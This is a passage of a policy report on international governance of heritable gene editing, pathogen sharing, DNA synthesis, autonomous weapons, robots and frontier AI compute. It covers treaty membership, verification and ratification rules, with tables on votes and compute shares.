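About 30 countries have ratified the convention. Britain and Germany never signed it, and the United States and China are not parties either. Britain thought its rules on embryo research were too strict, while Germany thought it gave too little protection to people who cannot consent to research. Neither objection was about Article 13, so a treaty on heritable editing alone might have attracted both countries. But narrow treaties can fail too. When the UN began work on a ban on cloning babies in 2001, almost every government opposed the practice, but some insisted that the ban also cover cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the General Assembly settled for a non-binding declaration.

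In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited this but carried no criminal penalty. His team had forged an ethics approval. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none alerted the public. Three years earlier, an international summit of scientists had said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with edited embryos until researchers resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed.

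A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Since 2021, implanting edited embryos has been a crime in China, punishable by up to seven years in prison. Professional norms had failed to stop the experiment, but the outcry from scientists helped push the government to act. The Oviedo Convention could not have bound China, and its members also rely on national criminal law to punish offenders.

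National laws are more widespread than the treaty. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing. Five of those 75 allowed exceptions, and none of the 96 explicitly permitted it. A clinic could still move to a country with no rule. Governments would also have trouble detecting violations, because an edited child looks like any other. He Jiankui's experiment became public because he wanted recognition for it.

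### Consent before a living organism crosses a border

The Cartagena Protocol, in force since 2003, has more than 170 parties. It covers living modified organisms, which are living things with new combinations of genes made by modern biotechnology. The importing country must be notified and agree before the first export of such an organism for release into the environment, such as a genetically modified seed for planting. The country has 270 days to decide based on a risk assessment, and a failure to reply does not count as consent. It may refuse even if the science is uncertain.

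Crops shipped as food, animal feed or raw material for factories are exempt from this procedure, although governments share information about them and can restrict them under their own laws. The protocol does not cover made-to-order DNA because DNA is not alive. Its consent rule is designed for organisms that someone ships, such as seeds, and is less suited to those that cross borders on their own, such as modified mosquitoes.

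The United States grows more genetically modified crops than any other country but cannot join the protocol, because it never ratified the parent treaty on biodiversity. The protocol still affects American exporters through the laws of importing countries, which they must obey. But when the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged European delays in approving modified crops, a World Trade Organization panel declined in 2006 to apply the protocol because none of the three was a party. The protocol may therefore offer little protection under trade law to a country that relies on it to refuse an American product.

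### Sharing viruses and vaccines

The World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement mainly requires countries to share things rather than restrict them. Countries can't sign or ratify it until they finish the annex setting the terms for sharing samples and benefits, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. It then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

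The dispute is about what a company owes for using a pathogen sample or its genetic sequence. Developed countries want people to have anonymous access to sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developing countries fear that a company could then make a vaccine from their data and owe them nothing, so they want users to accept enforceable contracts. The WHO has used such contracts for pandemic flu samples since 2011. They can bind a company even if its government stays outside the agreement, which matters because the United States has left the WHO.

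The case for open access is also strong. Chinese scientists published the coronavirus genome in January 2020, and vaccine developers began work within days. A registration system could preserve most of that speed if users accepted the terms online before downloading a sequence, but it would have to stop them from sharing copies with people who hadn't accepted the terms.

In September 2026, negotiators were still discussing which pathogens, laboratories and databases to cover, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for an advocacy group that supports developing countries. In November, they reaffirmed their aim of finishing the annex in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

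Sharing sequences widely makes DNA screening more important. If anyone can download the genome of a dangerous virus, suppliers have to check who is trying to synthesize it.

### DNA suppliers and chipmakers

Gene synthesis is civilian biotechnology's closest equivalent to the chip factories that could support an AI treaty, but the two chokepoints have different strengths.

| | Advanced AI chips | Made-to-order DNA |
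|---|---|---|
| Producers | One company makes nearly all of them | Many companies in many countries |
| Amount a violator needs | Thousands of chips for a large training run | Possibly a single order |
| What the seller can see | The buyer, but not what the chips will compute | The buyer and the sequence |
| After delivery | Chips stay useful for years and need power | Laboratories can copy DNA cheaply |

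Inspectors could miss a few hundred chips without much harm, whereas missing one order of dangerous DNA could be serious. But a DNA supplier can read the sequence a customer wants before making it, while a chip seller can't check in advance what a chip will be used for. Biotechnology would lose part of this advantage if desktop DNA synthesizers replaced central suppliers. Buyers could then decide what to make after the sale, as chip buyers can, so governments would have to rely on built-in restrictions that owners would have years to try to bypass.

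## Could a treaty control robots and autonomous weapons?

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In September 2026, experts from its member states agreed for the first time on what an international instrument might contain. In November, the members could not agree to start negotiations on turning that text into a treaty. Diplomats have paid much less attention to civilian robots, although an older treaty on motor vehicles sets binding rules for some of them.

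### Banning some weapons and restricting the rest

Many governments that want a treaty favour banning autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can adequately control, and restricting the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes a version of this in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It would forbid any autonomous weapon that a person could set off by approaching it, or whose target profile represents a person. A target profile is the pattern that a weapon's sensors look for, such as the shape and heat of a tank.

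The main argument for treating people differently is that soldiers gain protection under the laws of war as soon as they are wounded or surrender. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon could attack people on its own without a serious risk of breaking those laws. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire such weapons.

The ICRC would let the remaining weapons attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and radars. A tank remains a military target, while a bus that carries troops in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a December 2025 draft from the CCW's group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, also called for limits on how long a weapon operates, where it operates and how many attacks it makes. A ship's gun that shoots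 down incoming missiles would probably satisfy these rules if its crew could switch it off.

Armies would give up more under a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In Ukraine, both sides use small drones to hunt individual soldiers and have strong reasons to automate more of that work.

### What the experts agreed in September

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after arguing until the last day about its definition of an autonomous weapon. The December draft covered weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. Before the group adopted the final wording, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained for the record how he interpreted two phrases, according to a UN transcript.

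In den Bosch said the first phrase, "is capable of", makes the definition depend on what a weapon can do, regardless of its designers' intent or its main function. A gun with an automatic mode would therefore seem to count even if its crew normally fired it by hand. States had proposed definitions based on purpose or primary function, but the group did not adopt them. Those definitions would have let a government exempt a weapon by describing it differently.

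The second phrase is "specific group of targets". Suppose a soldier sees three tanks and sends a drone to attack them. On the chair's reading, she has chosen the group herself, so the drone seems to fall outside the definition. If she sends it to attack any tank it finds in a valley, the drone selects the targets and falls within the definition. The distinction makes sense, but the same drone can be used in both ways.

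The report also calls for "control and human judgment" without specifying how much of either a weapon needs, so a government could accept the phrase and change very little. Turkey stated for the record that it understood the phrase to create no new legal standard and not to require constant, direct control. Russia said each state should decide how to exercise control.

Negotiators reached consensus partly by deleting the stricter passages. In the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held a week later, Brazil, Norway, Ireland and the ICRC listed the deletions. These included a ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit, and requirements for reliability, predictability and human approval of important changes to a mission. The July draft had already left out a ban on targeting people.

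The chair also removed a paragraph about making, stockpiling and transferring weapons that armies could not use lawfully. He explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had (UN, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The ICRC concluded that the final report mostly restates existing law, but still thought it was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

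### The November conference

The CCW's 128 parties held their five-yearly review conference from 16 to 20 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the parties open negotiations on autonomous weapons, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report. Campaigners wanted the parties to finish a treaty within a year. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

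On the first day, Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers, such as the ICRC and campaign groups, speak only at the end. No other state supported the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Disputes over procedure kept the parties from formally reviewing the convention's existing rules.

The talks ended in a compromise. The expert group will develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028, then recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol to the CCW. Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

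Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding treaty was "still open". Anews reported that the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The parties went further than renewing the old mandate, which had asked only for elements of an instrument. But the new group also works by consensus, so any government that opposed a treaty in November can block one in 2028, after armies have had two more years to build these weapons into their plans.

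### Who votes against limits

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so opponents of a treaty cannot veto its resolutions. These resolutions do not bind states, but the votes on them show which states object.

| Subject of the vote | For | Against | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, late 2025 | 167 | 5 | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Burundi |
| Human control of nuclear command systems, late 2025 | 118 | 9 | United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic |
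| Negotiating rules on autonomous weapons, October 2026 | 163 | 5 | United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus |

The 2025 figures come from the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, and the 2026 figures from Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The Assembly's disarmament committee held the October vote. A year earlier, 156 states had backed a milder resolution that asked the CCW's members to complete their text "with a view to future negotiation" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

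A government may follow a rule and still vote against a UN resolution that states it. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but all three later voted against a resolution demanding human control. The United States supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024, when only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against, but it has since become more hostile to UN action on them.

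### Why governments disagree

The United States argues that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons and that experts need more time to work out how. In September its delegate suggested that states voluntarily tell one another how they apply those laws. For the November conference it proposed non-binding guidelines, which would take five years to write. Its own armed forces follow a policy that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Pentagon can interpret or change on its own. In the week of the conference, Trump reached his spoken understanding with Xi about human involvement in major military decisions, but he did not support a treaty on the subject.

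Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. The second claim may be true of some weapons, such as a missile that can recognise a hospital and turn away. But it supports allowing weapons that pass strict tests, and negotiators dropped the requirements for reliability and predictability in September.

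Israel has also long maintained that existing law is enough. At the preparatory meeting it stressed that the experts' text left open what kind of instrument should follow. India was more open to further work, but wanted a mandate with plenty of time, no stigma attached to new technology and no rival talks elsewhere. It also said that states "inhabit different security realities", implying that a country with two nuclear-armed neighbours will not accept the same limits as New Zealand.

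Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) lists China among 40 countries that wanted new law, but notes that it supported a ban "on use only". In 2022 China proposed banning weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started, which would exempt almost any weapon with a working off switch. China can therefore support a treaty and still develop and build most autonomous weapons. In September it asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

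For Ukraine the argument is more immediate. Russian jamming cuts the radio link between pilots and drones, so Ukrainian engineers have built drones that steer themselves over the last few hundred metres once a pilot has picked a target. If software also picked the target, the drones would need no link, and one soldier could launch many more of them. In 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital technology, called fully autonomous drones "a logical and inevitable next step". Ukraine is short of soldiers and has little reason to give up such weapons while Russia keeps them.

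Supporters of a treaty reply that general laws leave too much for each army to decide. Austria warned in September of many conflicting national interpretations. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, feared unlawful killings for which nobody would be held accountable, and urged governments to act before armies come to depend on the weapons. These are good reasons to want clearer rules, but they do not address Ukraine's problem of how to know that Russia would obey them.

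### Two drones that differ only in software

Two drones can have the same motors, camera, computer and explosive charge and differ only in their software. One sends a picture of its target to a soldier and waits for her to press a button before attacking, while the other attacks as soon as it finds a target.

An inspector could dismantle both drones and find no difference between them. If the army let him read the software, he could identify the version that waits, but a technician could replace that software the next day, perhaps on thousands of drones. Armies will also hesitate to show rivals the software, because it would reveal how the drones recognise targets and how to fool them. Turkey, a large exporter of drones, said in September that nothing in the experts' text required states to share source code.

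The definition agreed in September makes this even harder. If "capable of" refers to the installed software, an update can bring a weapon within the definition or take it out overnight. If it includes what the hardware could do with different software, many modern drones would qualify.

Watching the drones in battle would not settle the matter either. The first drone needs a working link to its operator, so an attack under heavy jamming might suggest that no operator was in control. But some drones trail a thin optical fibre that jamming cannot affect, and others continue towards a target that a pilot chose before the link failed. In 2021 a UN panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Experts still disagree about whether those drones chose any targets themselves. In November 2026 experts told the German news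 agency DPA that there was still no evidence of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use, while campaigners told the Associated Press that armies had already deployed some.

Inspectors would also have to decide what counts as human approval. Suppose one operator supervises 50 drones, and each finds a possible target every ten minutes. She has to make a decision every 12 seconds. She approves each strike, but may not have time to check whether a figure on the screen is holding a rifle or a shovel.

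### Sealed records and hardware locks

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a sealed record of every attack. The record would show what the weapon's sensors detected, who approved the attack and when. The army would keep the record secret but give an international body a hash of it, a short code computed from the data that would no longer match if anyone altered the record. If an attack later looked unlawful, investigators could ask for the record and check it against the hash.

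This would prevent an army from rewriting the record after a scandal. It could also show whether an operator had spent a minute on the decision or one second. But a hash cannot prove that the original record was true. A program could press the button itself and log a soldier's name. An army could also leave an attack out of the record, and investigators would notice the gap only if they linked the wreckage to a particular drone.

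Records would be more useful within an army that wanted to obey the rules. Commanders could use them to find units that approved targets too quickly, and courts could use them to identify who was responsible. Between rivals, records would mainly make lying harder, since a government would have to forge ones that matched its radio traffic, videos and witness accounts.

Another remedy is to make the two drones physically different. A manufacturer could fit the explosive charge with a separate lock that opens only when it receives a coded signal from an operator's handset. The United States has used coded locks on nuclear weapons since the 1960s. Inspectors could check the lock without reading the targeting software. However, jamming would also block the signal, which would remove the main advantage of autonomy. A state that wanted to cheat could also bypass the lock or connect the handset to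 a computer.

Such weaknesses help explain why Harack and colleagues expected verification of AI-enabled weapons to improve only from "very limited" to "limited" in about five years. Small drones are harder to monitor than data centres, which stay in one place and draw a lot of power. Armies scatter the drones across a battlefield and expect to lose them.

The September text does not provide for international inspections. Under the December draft, states were to review their own weapons and investigate their own incidents. Such self-policing is normal for the laws of war, which most armies teach their soldiers without foreign inspectors. It might be enough for rules that armies find useful for discipline, but it is a weak basis for giving up an advantage that could decide a battle.

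### Why blinding lasers were easier to ban

Supporters often cite the 1995 ban on blinding lasers because CCW members adopted it before any army had used the weapon widely. The United States had opposed a ban, then changed its policy weeks before the final negotiations and cancelled a portable laser that could damage eyes. A Chinese company had displayed a blinding laser for sale that year. China, Russia and the United States all later joined the protocol.

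The protocol on blinding laser weapons bans using or transferring them, but not making or keeping them. It has held up well without inspectors, so verification is not always necessary.

But the great powers gave up little by banning blinding lasers, which offer few military advantages over rifles, and armies could keep their other lasers. Violations would also leave evidence, since doctors can recognise laser injuries to the eye. Wounds would not reveal violations of a ban on autonomous weapons in the same way, because a bomb causes the same injuries whether a person or a program chose the target.

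The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers defines the banned weapons by what their makers designed them to do. For autonomous weapons, the experts chose a definition based on capability, which leaves fewer loopholes but covers many more useful weapons. A protocol limited to weapons built to attack people would be closer to the 1995 model. The great powers might still refuse it, because blinding lasers were a minor addition to their arsenals, while drones that find infantry are becoming central.

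### A treaty without the main military powers

Governments that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW so that no single state could block it. Other treaties were negotiated this way, on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The General Assembly could also start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. The News' *'Killer robots'* reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready to consider a process outside the current framework.

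A treaty of this kind can affect countries that don't join it. Textron, the last American maker of cluster bombs, stopped producing them in 2016, after foreign governments banned them and some investors began to avoid companies that made them. But the US government still had large stocks and sent some to Ukraine in 2023. Pressure on companies would also work less well against small drones, because a workshop can assemble them from parts made by the ordinary electronics industry.

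Singapore told the September meeting that a treaty could hardly be effective if the states most able to build autonomous weapons did not join. South Africa, which wants a binding treaty, also warned against moving the talks. The recent withdrawals from the landmine treaty show that their concern is reasonable.

Supporters could reply that the CCW has had more than a decade to act, and that waiting for the great powers gives each of them a veto. A treaty with fewer members could at least agree on definitions and ban its members from selling autonomous weapons that target people. It would do little for Ukraine, but it might slow the spread of these weapons to police forces and to wars in which neither side can make them.

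### How vehicle rules become binding

Governments have had more success regulating civilian machines, especially cars. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) manages a 1958 treaty on vehicle standards. Its parties, about 60 in all, include the EU, Britain and countries outside Europe such as Japan, South Korea and Australia.

Suppose a Japanese company wants to sell a car with a new braking system. It sends the design and some test vehicles to an authority in one member country, which checks them against the relevant UN regulation. If the car passes, other members that apply the regulation must accept the approval without repeating the tests. The company saves money and gains access to many markets, so it has a reason to follow the rules. If a member later finds cars that do not match the approved type, the authority that granted the approval must act.

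The treaty's parties can also add regulations to keep up with technology, without ratifying each one as a separate treaty. A four-fifths majority can adopt a new regulation, which takes effect about six months later unless more than a fifth of the parties object. A party that objects is not bound by the regulation.

These procedures already cover some automated driving. A regulation from 2020 allows cars to drive themselves in certain traffic on motorways while a driver stays ready to take over, and Germany approved a Mercedes-Benz system under it in 2021. The car must record when the system was in control. Another regulation requires manufacturers to track software versions and submit changes that affect approval for checking. Carmakers accept activity records and software checks because opening their records to officials helps them sell cars. Armies resist both measures for autonomous weapons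 because sharing such records could lead to defeat in battle.

In January 2026 a UNECE working party approved a draft regulation for self-driving vehicles that don't need a driver ready to take over. A manufacturer would have to present evidence that its system is safe, test it on tracks and roads, let officials audit how the company manages risks, and report problems after sale. UNECE's vehicle forum was due to vote on the draft in June. If adopted then, it could take effect in early 2027 at the soonest, because of the waiting period for objections. Approval would not override traffic laws that still require a driver.

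The United States and China do not belong to the 1958 treaty. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the government intervenes if it finds a fault. UNECE has prepared a parallel text under a 1998 agreement that includes both countries, but members of that agreement do not have to accept each other's vehicle approvals. A government that votes for a rule under the agreement must begin considering it for national law, but does not have to adopt it.

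### Could other robots follow cars?

A treaty on humanoid or delivery robots could work the same way. Members would agree on safety tests, accept one another's approvals and keep untested robots off their markets. The tests might cover emergency stops, how hard a robot can push a person, and protection against hackers. Hacking gives governments a reason to cooperate. In 2025 security researchers reported a flaw in several robots from the Chinese company Unitree that could let one infected machine take over others nearby.

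Compliance with such a treaty would be fairly easy to verify. An official could buy a robot in a shop, test it and compare its software with the approved version, much as inspectors could send test orders to DNA suppliers. A manufacturer might still install different software later, but it would risk losing every market that relied on the approval.

The main difficulty is that most countries have no system for approving these robots, so there are no approvals for other countries to recognise. Local rules often govern delivery robots. In 2017 San Francisco capped their speed at 3 miles an hour and allowed only a handful of permits, while Pennsylvania has allowed them on pavements at up to 12 miles an hour since 2020. The EU is further ahead, because its new machinery rules will apply from January 2027 to robots on its market, including some whose safety functions use machine learning. If other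 governments copied the European tests, they could later agree to recognise one another's results.

Manufacturers may soon want a shared approval system for robots themselves. Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoid robots and would benefit from a single approval that was valid in China, Europe and Japan. But governments may prefer to keep foreign robots out, and a government that fears spying will not accept a rival's safety certificate. In December 2025 the American communications regulator stopped authorising new models of foreign-made drones, citing national security, though it later allowed some exceptions.

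Rules on market access would also not cover the most dangerous robots, because an army can build or buy its own machines without approval to sell them to the public. Safety approval could make it harder for a criminal to turn a delivery robot into a weapon, but it could not stop a state from doing so.

### What export controls already do

Governments restrict sales of the more capable drones through two informal groups. The 35 members of the Missile Technology Control Regime have agreed to be most cautious about drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The Wassenaar Arrangement, with 42 members, covers much smaller drones, including those that can fly out of the operator's sight for an hour or more. Neither group's rules are legally binding, and each government decides which sales to license. A cheap attack drone that flies for 15 minutes usually falls below both thresholds.

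China, the largest producer of small drones, belongs to neither group. Since 2023 it has required licences to export some drones and parts, and has banned exports of any civilian drone that the seller knows is for military use. Chinese parts have still reached both the Russian and Ukrainian armies, often through intermediaries. The controls have raised prices and caused shortages, but both countries still make millions of drones.

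Controls on robots are narrower. The Wassenaar list includes robots built to handle explosives or withstand strong radiation, but not ordinary humanoid robots. Governments may have more influence by controlling materials. In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export certain rare-earth magnets, which the motors in many robots need. Elon Musk said this had affected Tesla's humanoid robot, and that China wanted assurances that the magnets would not be used for military purposes. China can impose, tighten or remove that condition without negotiating a treaty.

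The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, already sets some binding limits on arms transfers. It has more than 110 parties, including China but not the United States or Russia. Parties must refuse to export combat aircraft, missiles and other listed weapons if they know the buyer would use them for genocide or certain war crimes. This duty applies whether or not a weapon chooses its own targets, so parties could agree to apply it to autonomous weapons without first defining autonomy. The treaty would still mostly exclude civilian drones that soldiers arm themselves.

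## Who would have to join, and what would keep them in?

Which countries a treaty needs as members depends on who can do what it forbids and who supplies the means to do it. The Arms Trade Treaty does some good without the United States or Russia, because every member that refuses to supply a war criminal removes one seller. But a cap on AI training that the United States did not join would not bind most of the world's frontier developers.

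| | Frontier AI | Biotechnology | Armed robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can do it | A few companies, mostly in the United States and China | Trained biologists in dozens of countries | Most armies and some armed groups |
| Who supplies what it needs | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan | DNA suppliers and machine makers in many countries | China for small-drone parts, and several exporters of complete drones |
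| Whose absence would defeat a treaty | The United States or China, and Taiwan if inspectors track chips | Any country with suppliers that don't screen orders | Any power that members expect to fight |

### Where the chips are and who makes them

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. Its older count, of large AI clusters in May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats such figures for China as minimums because the country reveals little about its data centres. By both estimates, the two countries together have more than 80%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that they will still have more than 80% in 2031, with just under 70% in the United States and about 15% in China.

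Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. All five are American, so one American law could cover most of the world's AI chips, including many in other countries, though the host governments would still decide whether inspectors could enter data centers there.

The chips depend on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, ASML's printing machines from the Netherlands, and companies in three other countries. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the chips. Japanese companies make more than 90% of the light-sensitive chemicals used in printing, and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make about 88% of the fast memory that TSMC packages with the processors, according to closelooknet's online market analysis *Who Owns the AI Chip Buildout?* (2026). Taiwan could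 cut off a violator's new chips within weeks. A Dutch embargo would work more slowly, since a factory can keep using the machines it has.

Taiwan is also the hardest supplier to bring into a treaty. China claims the island, and most governments don't recognise it as a state, so it could not simply join a UN agreement. But the IAEA has continued to inspect Taiwan's nuclear plants since Taiwan lost its UN seat in 1971, under an arrangement that involves the United States. Inspectors could visit TSMC's factories on similar terms if Beijing accepted them.

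China's own chip industry is still small. Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, Epoch AI estimates, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. Huawei does plan large improvements by 2030. For now, foreign suppliers have considerable influence over China's access to compute, but each time they use it, they give Beijing more reason to build a chip industry that doesn't depend on them.

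Countries that host data centres for others will matter more. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts of very large projects planned outside the United States, China and Europe, more than the 21 gigawatts it projects for all of Europe in 2031. Developers may never finish some of the planned projects. Australia, Malaysia and Japan plan smaller sites. Epoch AI notes that American export rules already generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips abroad. A treaty that counted only the chips inside each member's borders would miss those its companies rented elsewhere, so host governments would have to report who was using the chips in their countries.

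### Why biotechnology needs almost everyone

A small country outside an AI treaty poses little danger until it has thousands of chips, but one outside a treaty on DNA screening could defeat it if a single supplier there didn't screen orders. Members could ban DNA imports from that country, but customs officers would seldom find them in the post, because the amount of dried DNA needed to start an experiment is too little to see in a tube. Outbreaks also spread across borders, so members would share the consequences of an accident in a country that had never joined.

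In Barrett's model, countries sustain nearly worldwide cooperation only when they gain little from it overall. Screening may be an exception because it costs each country so little. A government with few laboratories has no strong reason to refuse, though it may need money and staff to enforce the rule. The BWC also costs its members little, and almost every country has joined. Israel never signed it and Egypt signed but never ratified it, for reasons that have more to do with their relations with each other than with biology.

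### Who makes and sells armed robots

China leads in small drones and their parts. Turkey's Baykar has sold its larger armed drone, the Bayraktar TB2, to more than 30 countries. Israel exports drones that circle an area and dive onto a target, and Azerbaijan used them against Armenia in 2020. Iran designed the long-range attack drone that Russia now builds in its own factory and launches at Ukrainian cities. The United States makes some of the most advanced models. Ukraine and Russia use more drones than anyone else.

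Whether a country could safely join a treaty on autonomous weapons depends on whether the countries it fears join too. Finland worries about Russia, so Brazil's membership would not reassure it. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of gas and germs in war, dealt with this by applying only between its members, and many states also reserved the right to retaliate if an enemy used such weapons first. A treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same. If Russia stayed out, Finland could then join and still use autonomous weapons against it, but Finland would have to keep building them, as would every other member with a dangerous neighbour outside the treaty.

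### Three routes to membership

An agreement between Washington and Beijing would immediately cover most of the world's AI compute, and either country could punish the other's cheating without waiting for anyone else. The National Institute for Public Policy objects that China is behind in models and hardware, so it would benefit from speeding up while everyone else slowed down. This is a good objection to an unverifiable slowdown, but a cap that inspectors could enforce would keep China behind.

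Other countries fear that the United States and China will make a deal without them. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, a commentary in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, warns that talks on strategic stability could turn into an effort to set rules for everyone. It advises India to use the two powers' competition for customers to influence how they define an "incident" and a "capability threshold" before they settle the terms. The two powers would need some of these other countries anyway, because they could not track chips without the suppliers.

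A second route begins with middle powers, such as the signatories of September's call for control of frontier AI. They include the United Arab Emirates, which is building very large data centres. But The Tribune notes that Japan, South Korea, Britain and India stayed out, which leaves the group without two of the main chip suppliers. If the suppliers united, they could in theory refuse chipmaking machines and memory to the United States and China, but ASML depends on American components, and Japan and South Korea rely on American troops. A middle-power coalition could more realistically agree on definitions, train inspectors and test monitoring equipment, so that the two powers had something ready to join.

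Miotti's plan in Persuasion falls between these two routes. The United States would ban superintelligence at home and then form a group of countries that did the same. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence, members would respond with export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence. The plan could start without China's signature, but Washington would then have to restrain its own companies before its main rival had promised anything.

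A universal treaty negotiated at the UN would give every country a say. It would suit DNA screening best, because a missing member does the most harm there. But it would be slow, and its most reluctant participants could weaken the text or keep it from taking effect.

### How nine countries hold up the test-ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. India blocked consensus on the text in the Geneva negotiations, so Australia took an identical draft to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted it by vote, but the treaty's terms still allowed some opponents to keep it from entering into force.

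The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Negotiators chose countries that had taken part in the talks and had nuclear reactors, since these were the most likely to be able to build a bomb. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *History of the Treaty*, 35 have ratified. The other nine are the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran and Egypt. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counts 187 states that have signed and 178 that have ratified, but the treaty is still not in force after 30 years.

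The clause had a sensible purpose, since no nuclear power wanted to give up testing while a rival could still test. But India called the clause unprecedented and contrary to customary law, because it put pressure on a country that had not agreed to the treaty.

The treaty has been of some use even though it has not taken effect. Its monitoring stations already operate, and only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon this century. But members cannot demand an inspection of a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect. In 2026 the UN's disarmament chief warned that if one country resumed testing, others could follow (The Korea Times, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026).

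The Montreal Protocol used a more flexible rule. It needed 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the listed chemicals, and it took effect in 1989, little more than a year after signature. A similar rule for AI could use shares of compute:

| Countries that join | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Everyone except the United States | 28% |
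| Everyone except China | 90% |
| The United States and China only | 82% |

If the treaty took effect once countries with two-thirds of the world's compute had joined, the United States could block it by staying out, but the treaty could also bind American companies without China. Only a threshold above 90% would guarantee China's membership, and then a few smaller countries with a tenth of the world's compute could also block the treaty. It would be simpler to make the treaty's start depend only on the United States and China joining. Negotiators could also let members waive the condition among themselves, as the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America did, which allowed countries to bring it into force for themselves one by one while others held back.

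### Getting a treaty through Washington

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it, and neither party has held 67 seats since 1967. In 1999 the Senate rejected the test-ban treaty, with 48 senators voting for it and 51 against.

Arms control treaties can pass the US Senate, which approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in 1997 and New START by 71 to 26 in 2010. But senators attached 28 conditions to the chemical treaty, one of which bars inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States abroad for analysis. Congress also let the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security. Senators worried about trade secrets might add similar exceptions to an AI treaty, and China could cite each one to justify an exception of its own.

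A president can avoid the two-thirds vote by making an executive agreement, which binds the country under international law just as a treaty does. Congress approves some of these agreements by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did the 1972 agreement limiting missile launchers. Others rest on the president's own powers. A 1961 American law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for any promise to reduce or limit the armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. That law would probably cover limits on armed robots, but lawyers could dispute whether it covers a cap on civilian training runs.

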